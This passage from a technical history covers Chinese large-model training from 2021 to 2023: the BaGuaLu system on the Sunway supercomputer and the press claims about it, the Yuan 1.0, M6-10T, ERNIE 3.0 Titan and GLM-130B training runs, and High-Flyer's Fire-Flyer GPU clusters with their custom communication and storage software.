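ParO, the part of the program that updates the parameters, follows the same principle as PanGu-alpha's optimizer parallelism. It works well with an all-reduce, in which each node first collects the complete sum for its own slice of the gradients and then shares that slice with the other nodes. A node can update its slice of the parameters between these two steps and then share the new parameters instead of the gradients.

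BaGuaLu also sets the number format by layer type, using 16 bits for layers that tolerate rounding and 32 bits for more sensitive ones. This made training 92% faster than using 32 bits throughout, although the chip's 16-bit peak is almost four times its 32-bit peak. If the 16-bit layers ran four times as fast and nothing else changed, a 92% gain would mean that they had taken just under two thirds of the original training time, with the rest spent on sensitive layers, communication and waiting for memory.

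A long run on this scale also needs frequent checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, because hardware fails. If each node failed once in ten years, a machine of 96,000 nodes would lose one every 55 minutes. A checkpoint holds the high-precision parameters and the running averages, which together take 12 bytes per parameter, or 23 terabytes for a 1.93-trillion-parameter model. Zheng said that the speed of writing to storage also depended on the network, and that the team made the most of the network by using enough processes and spreading them evenly over the supernodes.

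### How fast it ran

Ma and colleagues measured the speed of three models. The last column compares each speed with the 5.3-exaflops peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Parameters | Speed | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1.18 exaflops | 22% |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 exaflops | 19% |
| 174 trillion | 0.23 exaflops | 4% |

The 16-bit peak is a strict standard, because part of the work ran in 32 bits. Even so, 22% is well below the 52% that Narayanan and colleagues reached on 3,072 A100s, and close to the 19% that Ren and colleagues measured on Ascend processors with image-recognition networks. At 1.18 exaflops, the system was still fast enough to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training run in about three days.

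Other programs show that the processors themselves could do much better. Liu and colleagues reached 4.4 exaflops in a mixed-precision simulation of a quantum circuit on 107,520 nodes, about 74% of the 16-bit peak, by cutting the problem into pieces that the nodes can compute almost independently. A simulation of the airflow in a jet engine sustained 115.8 petaflops on about 58,333 nodes, according to The Next Platform, or 14% of the 64-bit peak. The utilisation for training a mixture-of-experts model lies between the two, because training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which suits the chip, but also needs constant communication.

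In two tests with 16 times as many nodes, BaGuaLu ran 12.5 and 11.3 times as fast, or 78% and 71% of the ideal gain. These are good results for a program that exchanges so much data, but Ma and colleagues criticised the machine's network because the narrow connections between supernodes slow this kind of training.

### The 174-trillion-parameter model

The published configuration accounts for the largest model's size. It has three layers with 96,000 experts each. These have the same structure as Wu Dao 2.0's experts but expand a token's 4,096 numbers to 73,728 instead of 24,576:

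3 layers × 96,000 experts × 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 174 trillion

GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its feed-forward matrices expand each token's vector by a factor of four. The factor is six in Wu Dao 2.0 and 18 in the BaGuaLu model, which has three layers. A network with so few layers and such wide experts is an odd design for a language model, but it is an efficient way to reach a high parameter count.

With one expert per layer, the same design would have about 2 billion parameters, including the attention matrices. If the gate picks one expert per layer, the model uses only about 2 billion parameters for each token, or about one in 86,000. Even the small CPM model uses more, at 2.6 billion.

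The model had one expert per layer for every node, so each node held about 1.8 billion parameters. At Liu and Jiang's 16 bytes per parameter, these need 29 gigabytes, less than a third of a node's memory, so storing the model was not difficult.

The drop to 0.23 exaflops probably has two causes. Each node holds a different expert, so a supernode contains no copies and nearly all the tokens have to cross the slow links. Each node must also update its 1.8 billion parameters at every step, even if only a few tokens reach it, and these updates take time but add little to the operation count.

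Training the model properly would have taken about 80 trillion tokens, assuming each of its 96,000 experts needed to process as many as a Wu Dao 2.0 expert did, about 830 million. That is more than 100 passes through all the Chinese and English text that the Wu Dao project had collected. By the six-operations rule, the training would have required about 10^24 FLOP, or 48 days on the whole supercomputer at 0.23 exaflops. The resulting model would have done no more computation per token than one with 2 billion parameters.

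Ma and colleagues report only speed for the models with 14.5 and 174 trillion parameters. Speed tests need only a few steps, in which the parameters barely change. Such tests show that the program can run at that size, so Ma and colleagues credit BaGuaLu in the abstract with the "capability" to train the largest model.

The abstract also compares the 174 trillion parameters with the number of synapses in a human brain, which Zheng put at about 100 trillion. But a parameter is one stored number, while a synapse is a living connection whose behaviour changes over time, and nobody has shown that the two are equivalent. The parameter count also indicates little about the model's ability, since the model had not learned anything.

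### Five hundred steps

Ma and colleagues trained the smallest of the three models, with 1.93 trillion parameters, for 500 steps on half of the machine. They stopped there "due to budgetary concerns". By then the loss had fallen to 3.46, which they described as near convergence.

The run shows that the system worked. A model guessing evenly among 40,000 tokens, the size of PanGu-alpha's vocabulary, has a loss of 10.6. The loss fell to 3.46, which means the gradients were correct, the 16-bit arithmetic did not overflow, and tens of thousands of nodes stayed synchronized.

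The evidence does not support "near convergence". CPM and Wu Dao 2.0 each trained for 20,000 steps, and the PanGu-alpha team considered its largest model under-trained after 260,000. A language model's loss typically falls steeply at first and then declines slowly for a very long time, so the curve can look nearly flat after 500 steps when most of the training remains.

The loss value supports the same conclusion. A loss of 3.46 corresponds to a perplexity of about 32, while the final training loss of PanGu-alpha's 2.6-billion-parameter model corresponds to 14. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and probably different vocabularies, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by those differences alone. No benchmark scores are known for the model either.

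The group stopped because it could not pay for more than 500 steps on half the nodes, even though it had a working program, a machine that could match GPT-3's training operations in days, and members from some of China's best-funded AI organisations. This suggests that cost limited how much of the country's computing capacity researchers could use.

### What the press made of it

The news reached a wider public in June 2022, weeks after the American supercomputer Frontier took first place in the Top500. South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* reported that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters and described it as "as sophisticated as a human brain", but the team had done neither. One of the researchers, who asked not to be named because the subject was sensitive, confirmed to the newspaper that the presentation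 was genuine.

The article also ranked the Sunway machine alongside Frontier. That may be roughly right for 64-bit speed if Kahaner's figure of 1.05 exaflops is correct, since Frontier had scored 1.102 exaflops on Linpack. BaGuaLu's 1.18 exaflops doesn't support the comparison, because much of that computation used 16-bit numbers.

The Tom's Hardware article *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* repeated the claim about training and credited the work to the centre that designed the processor, although the conference programme lists no author from there. The theoretical 16-bit peak of 96,000 nodes is 5.3 exaflops, and Liu and colleagues measured 4.4 exaflops in their simulation, but the article treated the two figures as a sign that Chinese performance numbers were unreliable.

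The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* was more accurate, reporting that the researchers had trained a 1.93-trillion-parameter model and shown that the system could handle the two larger sizes. Zheng was less careful in his Guiyang speech. He first said that the system could support training models with up to 174 trillion parameters, then called the result the first pretrained model on the scale of the brain's synapses.

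### Sunway and the BaGuaLu team after 2022

Zheng continued to argue that China should train language models on its supercomputers. In April 2024 he told China Daily that some of the country's 14 national centres had spare capacity (Ma and Yang, 2024, *China uses supercomputer for AI training amid US curbs on Nvidia chips*). His team had trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama and Baichuan, on a Chinese-made supercomputer. He said that the results matched those from Nvidia hardware at a sixth of the cost of renting Nvidia chips. That July he put the saving at about 82%, according to Sun (2024) in *China’s AI Chip Ecosystem Needs Improvement*.

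China Daily did not name the supercomputer, but it was most likely the new Sunway, given the team's history. The saving is a difference in price, so it does not show that the supercomputer did the work more efficiently. A state centre with idle machines can charge very little for them, and Nvidia chips were scarce and expensive in China at the time.

Zheng thought software was the main obstacle for Chinese chips. He listed ten kinds they needed, including compilers, communication libraries and fault-recovery systems. He said customers would be satisfied with a chip that had 60% of a foreign rival's speed if its software was good, but not with one that had 120% if its software was poor.

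Several Tsinghua graduates started a company, Qingcheng Jizhi, on this basis. Founded in December 2023, it writes system software for Chinese AI chips in the same ten areas, according to TMTPost. Zhipu AI, the company that grew out of Tang's laboratory, bought a stake of about 2%. TMTPost's *Tsinghua-Backed Startup Qingcheng Jizhi Open-Sources Large Model Inference Engine "Chitu"* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the start-up and a Tsinghua team under Zhai Jidong, another BaGuaLu co-author, released Chitu, open-source software for running trained models on Nvidia GPUs and Chinese chips. The company also sells a training system called Bagualu, which its entry in G2's software directory, *Qingcheng Jizhi Bagualu*, describes as a product for GPU clusters.

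Work on the Sunway machine's software continued with *SwFormer* (Wu, Zhu and Chen, 2025), which improved the mode in which one process uses all six core groups, as BaGuaLu does. According to the paper, earlier work had mostly sped up single core groups, even though the shared mode offers the memory that larger models need. SwFormer divides each operation into small blocks and uses measurements made in advance to pick the best division. This made the training of GPT-3-style models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as with existing Sunway libraries. Automatically reordering the blocks gave a further speedup of up to 1.32 times. If both gains applied in full to the same model, they would cut about 40% of the training time that the existing libraries still needed more than three years after BaGuaLu.

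Scientists have used the machine more visibly for neural networks that assist simulations. The flame study is one example, and *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) is another. The 2022 paper noted that AI software had improved greatly since TaihuLight. A later team trained a network to predict where the electrons in a molecule are likely to be, according to Tom's Hardware. The program generates its own training examples by sampling arrangements of electrons, so the project needed no collection of text.

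Zhao, Gu and colleagues, some of them from the centre that developed the SW26010-Pro, describe a dedicated Sunway accelerator card for AI, with four core groups connected in a ring. They aim to reduce the communication delays that arise when training large models on it.

No large language model is publicly known to have been trained to completion on the new Sunway between Wu Dao 2.0 and December 2026, except possibly the 7-billion-parameter models, which Zheng's team may have trained there. Tang's group went back to Nvidia GPUs for its next large model, the dense GLM-130B.

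## 2021 to 2022: models trained on Nvidia GPUs and mixed hardware, and GLM-130B

While the BaGuaLu team was working on the Sunway supercomputer, Chinese companies were training models larger than GPT-3 on Nvidia GPUs, which they could still buy without a licence. Alibaba, Baidu and the server maker Inspur published papers on such models between October and December 2021. In 2022, Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua trained GLM-130B on Nvidia A100s, after first getting its training program running on three kinds of Chinese processor.

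### Three company models from late 2021

Inspur trained Yuan 1.0, a dense Chinese language model with 245.7 billion parameters, on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 GPUs (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *Yuan 1.0*, 2021). The team chose the model's width and number of layers to suit the cluster. The arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of its width, while the data that GPUs exchange grows only in proportion to the width, so GPUs spend more of their time computing when layers are wide. Extra layers lengthen the pipeline and add idle time. The team therefore used 76 layers with a width of 16,384, the same width as PanGu-alpha's largest model.

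Eight GPUs shared each matrix, and the layers formed 38 pipeline stages of two layers each. One copy of the model took 304 GPUs, and seven copies filled the cluster. Each copy processed 480 microbatches per step, so pipeline idle time was about 8% of the ideal computing time. The GPUs sustained 45% of their theoretical peak. The paper doesn't specify the GPU type, but at that utilisation the run would have taken about two weeks on A100s or five weeks on V100s.

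Wu and colleagues put the computation at 4,095 petaflop/s-days, compared with GPT-3's 3,640. But they counted eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, because their GPUs repeated the forward pass to save memory. With six operations, as in the GPT-3 figure, the total is about 3,070. They used the same eight-operation formula to calculate 796 petaflop/s-days for PanGu-alpha, which implies a little over 40 billion tokens. That agrees with VentureBeat's figure, though the two may not be independent.

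The training text came from a 5-terabyte corpus that the team filtered from more than 850 terabytes of raw data. The team's list of sensitive words had 9,759 entries, compared with 724 for PanGu-alpha. If the corpus had the same ratio of tokens to bytes as PanGu-alpha's, the model was trained on about a seventh of it.

Yuan 1.0 beat PanGu-alpha and an earlier, 10-billion-parameter ERNIE model by wide margins on two question-answering tests. Its scores on some other tests depended heavily on how the researchers interpreted its output. When classifying product reviews as positive or negative, it got 54.3% right, barely better than guessing, but 86.9% after the team corrected for its general preference for certain answer words and gave each answer several synonyms. In another test, 83 people tried to tell the model's poems, news, stories and dialogues from those written by humans and were right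 49% of the time. Most of those interviewed said they had credited the better text to a human, so the test measured their preferences as much as their ability to spot machine-written text.

Alibaba's M6 series put memory first. M6 models learn from text and from images with captions, and a version from earlier in 2021 already had a trillion parameters. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, trained a mixture-of-experts model ten times that size on 512 V100s in about ten days. Nearly all its parameters are in the experts:

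48 layers × 10,240 experts × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 10 trillion

In 16-bit form these take up 20 terabytes, more than the roughly 16 terabytes that 512 V100s with 32 gigabytes each can hold. The team dealt with this in two stages:

1. All 48 layers use a single set of parameters, about 209 billion. The model does the arithmetic of a 48-layer network but fits on 256 GPUs, and a step takes 14 seconds.
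2. The team copies the shared layer 48 times, spreads the copies over 512 GPUs and lets them diverge. Much of the model now sits in the servers' ordinary memory and moves to the GPUs when they need it, so a step takes about 180 seconds.

To decide when to switch, the researchers periodically trained the model for about half an hour in each form and compared how quickly the loss fell. They also kept as many layers as possible on the GPUs, because the connection to ordinary memory was the bottleneck. In a test with a 78-billion-parameter model on eight V100s, keeping half of the layers on the GPUs cut the step time from 89 seconds to 45.

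M6-10T was trained for 15,000 steps. If the whole run took ten days, the first stage covered about 11,000 steps in less than two days, and the remaining 4,000 took about eight days. At eight examples per GPU per step, the model was trained on at most 61 million examples, about as many as the 2.6-billion-parameter CPM.

Lin and colleagues showed that their method reached a given loss sooner than training the full model from the start, but not whether the ten trillion parameters made the model better at any task. Their smaller experiments give some reason to doubt that they did. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained in two stages reached a perplexity of 16.52 on a standard test, barely better than the 16.59 of a model a quarter of its size, and it was slightly worse at summarising.

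Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense model with 260 billion parameters, is the only one of the three trained partly on Chinese chips. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe using V100s at Baidu and Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory, whose director, Gao Wen, was a co-author. The model learned to predict missing words, put shuffled sentences in order, link text to facts in a database, and distinguish human paragraphs from ones written by an earlier ERNIE model. Its 48 main layers have GPT-3's width of 12,288, but their feed-forward matrices expand each token's vector to 16 times that width instead of four. The team chose this design because a wider model's output table would not have fit on one server with eight 32-gigabyte chips.

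The work had to be divided differently for Ascends than for GPUs. ERNIE's last layers are small, and an Ascend spent proportionally more time than a GPU on starting each small operation, so a division designed for GPUs left part of the pipeline waiting. With a new division, training ran 2.17 times as fast on 1,920 Ascends as it had on 1,568, and throughput per chip rose by about 77%. The engineers also had to give all inputs a fixed size, because Ascends handled changing sizes poorly.

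These figures show how much the software mattered on Ascends, but not the chips' absolute speed. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021), which describes Baidu's training software, reports 48.65% utilisation for a 146-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s. Its Ascend results for ERNIE are comparisons between configurations.

Sun and colleagues reported record results on 68 datasets but noted that the model was still undertrained and that training was continuing. This matters for GLM-130B, whose developers used the unfinished model as their Chinese baseline.

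### What GLM-130B learned to do

Tang's group conceived GLM-130B in December 2021 as a dense model for Chinese and English that anyone could download. The group wanted it to run on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s, or 320 gigabytes in total. At 16-bit precision, its 130 billion parameters take 260 gigabytes, which leaves some memory for computation.

The model learns by filling gaps in text, using the General Language Model method from the Wu Dao project. For example, if the program removes "froze in January" from "The river froze in January and the boats stopped", the model predicts "January" from the rest of the sentence plus "froze in".

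About 30% of the sequences had short gaps of this kind, which averaged three tokens and together covered 15% of the text. The other 70% had one long gap at the end. Filling it is close to GPT-3's task, except that the model interprets each word before the gap using both the earlier and later words in that passage. These sequences made up 95% of the training tokens. The other 5% came from 74 datasets of tasks with written instructions, such as answering questions or extracting names.

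With two-way context, the model scored 80.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of an English passage. When the researchers restricted it to the preceding text, it did about as well as GPT-3, which scored 76.2%.

### The search for GPUs

According to the project history by Tsinghua KEG, Tang's research group, no organisation wanted to pay for such a large model and give it away. A small donation of GPU time allowed the first test runs in January 2022. In March the group was still short of computing power but got the chance to test its program on several other machines. On 26 April Zhipu AI, which Tang and his colleagues had founded, agreed to sponsor the training run, which began on 6 May.

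Second-hand reports say that the GPUs were rented from the national supercomputing centre in Jinan and that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had only 480 A100s of its own. Neither claim has a known first-hand source. The team's history and its paper both credit Zhipu alone and do not say where the servers were. The paper's energy figures do not help locate them, because the 442.4 megawatt-hours it reports appears to be calculated rather than metered. It matches what 768 GPUs would use in 60 days at their rated 400 watts.

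Both claims are plausible. The team had access to the cluster for a fixed 60 days, which is consistent with a rental, and 480 GPUs would have been too few for the run. The Jinan claim would be significant if true, because the centre had been on the Entity List since April 2021.

### Porting the program to Chinese processors

In March the group tried machines with four kinds of processor: Nvidia GPUs, Huawei's Ascend 910, the Sunway processor and the DCU, a GPU-like accelerator from Hygon, which the US had listed in 2019 as Higon. The group had to adapt its training program to each because their basic operations differ. It eventually got the program running on all four, which it called a surprising achievement.

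The group published no speeds for any of the Chinese processors, and no full training run of GLM-130B on them is known. Its month-by-month log records some of the difficulties, mostly without naming the machine:

- Training ran much more slowly than the team had calculated, because operations that treat each number separately were slow on long vectors. This fits the Ascend 910, whose vector unit has 1/32 of its matrix unit's speed.
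- One machine had so little memory per processor that the model needed many pipeline stages. Keeping them busy pushed the batch up to 12,000 sequences, which made the model learn worse.
- Jobs would not start on more than 2,000 nodes until the engineers changed the network settings of the operating system. After that they could use 6,000. Cloud Brain II had only 512 servers, so this was probably the Sunway machine or a large Hygon one.

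The 768 A100s used for the actual training run had a combined 16-bit peak of about 240 petaflops, less than a quarter of Cloud Brain II's and about a twentieth of the new Sunway's, so the team did not choose them for peak speed. The team did not explain its choice, but the circumstances suggest two reasons. Zhipu offered 60 days on one cluster, while the team had used the other machines only for test runs of GLM-130B. By April the team had also learned how to get good speed out of the A100, for example by using sequences of 2,048 tokens, whereas its program was new on the Chinese chips.

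### The run

The cluster had 96 servers with eight A100s each. Each matrix was split across four GPUs and the layers were divided into eight pipeline stages, so one copy of the model took 32 GPUs. The cluster ran 24 copies in parallel. Of the model's 70 layers, the six middle stages had nine each, and the first and last stages had eight each because they also held the token embedding tables. With 176 microbatches per copy, the pipeline was idle 3.8% of the time.

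According to Tsinghua University, the GPUs reached 43.3% of their peak, or 32.5% excluding the forward pass that was repeated to save memory. At the lower figure, the six-operations rule gives about 46 days for 400 billion tokens. The run lasted 58 days, from 6 May to 3 July 2022, so roughly a fifth of the time was not spent on that computation. The team reported many hardware failures and published notes on every restart, and OpenI has a copy of the notes.

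### Instabilities and fixes

Before the final run, more than 30 trials at this scale failed. Some failures were caused by ordinary bugs, which were slow to find because a large run can go on for days before its loss shows a problem.

| Period in 2022 | Problem | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hardware failed at random | Tested the machines before each run |
| March | Training did not resume correctly from a saved copy | Found that the program had not saved the random seed for its data |
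| April | Loss diverged after a week | Found that pipeline stages used different seeds, so the answers did not match the inputs |
| April | Gradients of the input table were huge | Scaled them down |
| May to June | Loss still diverged with two methods of normalisation | Computed part of the attention step in 32 bits |
| May to June | The instruction data contained the wrong datasets | Replaced them after about 20,000 steps |

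The harder problems came from 16-bit arithmetic, and the team traced them to three causes. The first was that values grew from layer to layer, because each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. The team adopted DeepNorm, a recent method that multiplies this signal by a constant (about 11.8 for 70 layers) before the addition and then normalises the sum. Each layer therefore changes the signal only slightly, and the signal's size stays bounded.

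The second cause was attention scores too large for a 16-bit number. The rearranged arithmetic that had stabilised CogView was not enough at this size, so the team computed the step that turns scores into attention weights in 32 bits. It could have used BF16, another 16-bit format with a far wider range, but BF16 took about 15% more memory in its tests and did not work on older GPUs such as the V100. The paper presents DeepNorm as the turning point, but according to the log, training with DeepNorm still diverged until the team switched this step to 32 bits.

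The third was the table that converts tokens into vectors. Early in training its gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and a jump in gradient size usually came a few steps before a collapse. A one-line fix in the forward pass replaces each vector with one tenth of itself plus nine tenths of a copy that passes no gradient back. This leaves the value unchanged but shrinks the gradient to a tenth. In the final run the loss diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking this gradient further helped each time.

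The team mistakenly included datasets in GLM-130B's instruction data that other researchers reserved for testing models on unfamiliar tasks. The error lasted for almost half of the run's roughly 46,000 steps. The team advised users not to test the model on any dataset in the instruction data.

### Scores published in 2022

The team compared GLM-130B with the original GPT-3 of 2020:

| Test | GPT-3 | GLM-130B |
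|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, five examples (accuracy, %) | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (accuracy, %) | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| BIG-bench-lite, 24 varied tasks, no examples | 4.35 | 13.31 |
| The same, one example | 11.34 | 14.91 |
| The same, three examples | 13.18 | 15.12 |
| Held-out text from the Pile, an English collection (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.742 | 0.634 |

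The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Both were far below the 90% that leading models have since passed. GLM-130B's lead was largest on BIG-bench-lite without examples, and it shrank as examples were added. The researchers suggested that the two-way view and the instruction data helped most when the model had no examples to follow.

GLM-130B outscored ERNIE 3.0 Titan by a reported average of 24.26% on seven Chinese datasets and 12.75% on five others, but Baidu's published scores for Titan came from a model that was still in training. On two reading comprehension tests GLM-130B did at least 260% better, possibly because writing an answer to a question about a passage resembles filling a gap in a text.

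For most users, the more important result was that GLM-130B could run on little hardware. The team stored its parameters as 4-bit numbers, which cut the memory requirement to about 70 gigabytes and barely changed its scores. LAMBADA fell from 80.2% to 79.5%, and MMLU stayed at 44.8%. Four RTX 3090 gaming GPUs could then run the model, while the largest Wu Dao model would have needed more than 100 data-centre GPUs.

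The MMLU score was still rising when the team's 60 days ran out. Research published that spring by the British laboratory DeepMind had suggested training a model of this size on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the team had used. That would have taken the same cluster 19 months at the same speed. The team began looking for sponsors so that it could continue training.

### Other models from the team

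While GLM-130B was training on A100s, the group was also training CodeGeeX, a smaller model for writing computer programs, on Chinese chips. According to Tang's 2023 slides, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, CodeGeeX trained on more than 1,000 Ascend 910s. The team had considerably sped up the model's basic operations on that chip. CodeGeeX had 13 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GLM-130B, so it was easier to train on the hardware.

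The group turned GLM-130B into a chatbot, ChatGLM, by training it further on program code, instructions and human ratings of its answers. It offered this large version only as an online service, but in March 2023 it released ChatGLM-6B, an open model with 6.2 billion parameters that needed only 6 gigabytes of memory in 4-bit form. By the time of Tang's slides, ChatGLM-6B had been downloaded more than 10 million times. Demand for GLM-130B itself was more specialised. Tsinghua KEG (2023) counted requests from more than 1,000 research institutions between August 2022 and March 2023.

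## 2020 to 2023: High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer clusters and DeepSeek's first models

High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computer models to choose its trades, already owned thousands of A100s while Tang's group was searching for GPUs to train GLM-130B. The fund built two AI clusters, Fire-Flyer 1 and Fire-Flyer 2, and in 2023 it founded the AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained its first language models on clusters of A100s and of a newer Nvidia chip.

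### How a hedge fund came to own 10,000 GPUs

High-Flyer started in 2015 and became the first quantitative hedge fund to raise more than 100 billion yuan (around $15 billion), according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. High-Flyer says in its company history that it made its first trade chosen by a deep-learning model on 21 October 2016 and that almost all its strategies used AI by the end of 2017. Single machines then became too slow for its models. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the fund had roughly 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000.

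| | Fire-Flyer 1 | Fire-Flyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 2020 | 2021 |
| Accelerators | 500 at first, then 1,100 | About 10,000 A100s |
| Reported cost | About 200 million yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| End of operation | After 18 months | Still running in 2024 |

The Reuters reporter Baptista writes that both clusters consisted entirely of A100s. That is doubtful for Fire-Flyer 1, because High-Flyer's history mentions only "accelerator cards", and 于's interview dates the fund's first A100s to 2021, a year after that cluster started.

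Fire-Flyer 2 probably did not have all its GPUs in 2021. High-Flyer reports that it later doubled the first phase's capacity by linking several 800-port switches. In the year of that extension, the cluster delivered 56.74 million GPU-hours at an average occupancy of at least 96%. At 96% occupancy, 10,000 GPUs would have delivered about 84 million over a full year. The lower total matches 5,000 GPUs for the first eight months and 10,000 after that.

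Liang told 于 in May 2023 that curiosity was the main reason for buying so many GPUs. He said trading alone would have needed only a few cards, but the fund also wanted to know how far AI could go, and GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that this would take a lot of computing power. By the time he gave this account, the success of ChatGPT had made the purchase look far-sighted. The design of Fire-Flyer 2 supports only part of his account, because its engineers had much smaller models than GPT-3 in mind.

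An and colleagues estimate that renting cloud computers for about two years can cost as much as buying a cluster. Liang put electricity and maintenance at only about 1% of the hardware cost per year, which is slightly low. The cluster draws just over 3 megawatts, or about 26 gigawatt-hours a year. At 0.5 to 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost 13 to 18 million yuan a year, or 1.3% to 1.8% of the cluster's billion-yuan cost.

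In April 2022 High-Flyer invited outsiders to apply for accounts on the cluster, according to its *开始使用 hfai* (2022). In the year of the extension, 27% of the GPU-hours, which would otherwise have been idle, went to research support. The cluster ran 1.35 million tasks that year, so an average task used 42 GPU-hours, or about five hours on one eight-GPU server. Most of the jobs were small; by comparison, GLM-130B's training run took more than a million GPU-hours.

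High-Flyer bought its A100s before September 2022, when the United States stopped their sale to China.

### The design of Fire-Flyer 2

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. One was a module on a special board, where fast links called NVLink connected all eight GPUs of a server, as in Nvidia's own DGX A100. The other was a card for a PCIe slot, the standard socket for add-on cards. High-Flyer chose the cards, which were cheaper and used less power, and connected them directly to the server's CPUs.

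| | Fire-Flyer 2 server | DGX A100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 A100 cards, 40 GB each | 8 A100 modules, 40 GB each |
| Links between GPUs | PCIe only; bridges between pairs came later | NVLink among all eight |
| 200-gigabit network cards | 1 | 9 |
| CPU cores | 64 | 128 |
| Main memory | 512 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Measured 16-bit matrix multiplication per GPU | 220 teraflops | 263 teraflops |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |

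Because each server had a single network card, High-Flyer could build a much smaller network. It used switches with 40 ports. In each of two zones, 40 switches each connect to 20 servers and to 20 further switches, which link the 40 together. Each zone therefore has 60 switches and room for 800 servers. The two zones need 120 switches, but An and colleagues count 122, so the other two probably handle the limited connection between the zones. Each zone has about 600 GPU servers, or 4,800 GPUs. This is close to half of the cluster, so the second zone was very likely the later extension.

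In the standard Nvidia design every GPU has its own network card for training traffic. Ten thousand GPUs then need 10,000 ports and a third layer of switches. An and colleagues compared the cost of the two designs in relative units:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Same servers, three-layer network | DGX design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 122 | 200 | 1,320 |
| Network price | 350 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Server price | 11,250 | 11,250 | 19,000 |
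| Total | 11,600 | 11,850 | 23,000 |

By these figures, Fire-Flyer 2 cost half as much as the DGX design. The cheaper servers account for about two thirds of the saving and the smaller network for one third. The two-zone layout itself saved only 2% of the total compared with a three-layer network for the same servers.

An and colleagues report that each server reaches 83% of the speed of a DGX for 60% of the price. These are the company's own figures, and no outside test is known. The 83% measures matrix multiplication on each GPU. It leaves out communication between GPUs, and a DGX cluster has eight times as many network cards for training traffic. The gap in training speed therefore depends on how much data the GPUs exchange.

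The price estimate is at least consistent with High-Flyer's billion yuan. Nvidia launched the DGX A100 at $199,000. At 60% of that price, 1,250 servers would cost about $150 million, just under 1 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time. If High-Flyer paid about that much per server, the billion yuan covered both halves of the cluster.

At the 220 teraflops per GPU measured in the test, the cluster's 10,000 A100s could realistically reach at most 2.2 exaflops, compared with a theoretical peak of 3.1.

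### HFReduce: adding gradients on the CPU

With so few network cards, the all-reduce was the most obvious weak point. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, was slow on these servers for two reasons. In its ring method, each GPU passes nearly twice the size of the gradients through its PCIe slot. The engineers learned, after consulting AMD and Nvidia, that the servers' AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers from a GPU to a network card, which limited these transfers to about 9 gigabytes per second on a card that could carry 25.

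High-Flyer wrote its own library, HFReduce, which adds the gradients on the CPUs. An and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Each of a server's eight GPUs copies its gradients in chunks to main memory. A separate part of the GPU does the copying, so training continues meanwhile.
2. As the chunks arrive, the CPUs add the eight sets into one.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network along two branching trees. Partial sums travel towards the root of each tree, and the total travels back.
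4. Each server copies the total to its eight GPUs.

Suppose two servers take part, and the gradients for one parameter add up to 20 on the first and 12 on the second. Only these two partial sums and their total, 32, have to cross the network, instead of 16 separate gradients. Each GPU sends its gradients through its slot once and receives the total once, about half the traffic of the ring method.

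In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs with 186 mebibytes of data, HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for NCCL. HFReduce was faster partly because it avoids a limitation of one generation of AMD processors, so its lead would not carry over in full to other servers.

The method's drawback is its heavy use of main memory. The count below is the number of times the CPUs, GPUs and network card read or write an amount of data equal to one GPU's gradients.

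| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs copy gradients to memory | 0 | 8 |
| CPUs add the eight sets | 8 | 1 |
| Exchange with other servers | 3 | 2 |
| Total returns to the GPUs | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 |

The last copy needs only two reads because a CPU can hold the data in its cache and pass it to four GPUs. With an ordinary copy it would need eight. The memory of these servers delivers about 320 gigabytes per second in practice, so the limit is:

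320 ÷ 24 ≈ 13.3 gigabytes per second

The engineers expected about 12 after other losses but measured only a little over 8. They traced the gap to two of the eight GPUs, which share one connection to the CPU. Each GPU can send 27 gigabytes per second, but the shared connection carries only about 37 for both, so the other six have to wait for them.

HaiScale, High-Flyer's training software, runs HFReduce during the backward pass, so the GPUs exchange the gradients of some layers while computing those of others. On the image-recognition network VGG16, HaiScale took half as long as PyTorch with NCCL and kept 88% of the ideal speed-up from 32 to 512 GPUs. VGG16 is a favourable test because it has many parameters relative to its computation, so the all-reduce takes up a large share of each step.

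### Storage, shared use and failures

The GPU servers also have to read training data and save their progress. High-Flyer wrote a file system for this, 3FS (Fire-Flyer File System), and ran it on 180 storage servers with 16 solid-state drives each. The storage specialist Lockwood puts the raw capacity at 44 petabytes. Half of that is usable because 3FS keeps two copies of everything. Each storage server has two network cards, one for each zone, so all the GPU servers can reach the same data. Together the cards could send 9 terabytes per second, and the engineers measured 8.

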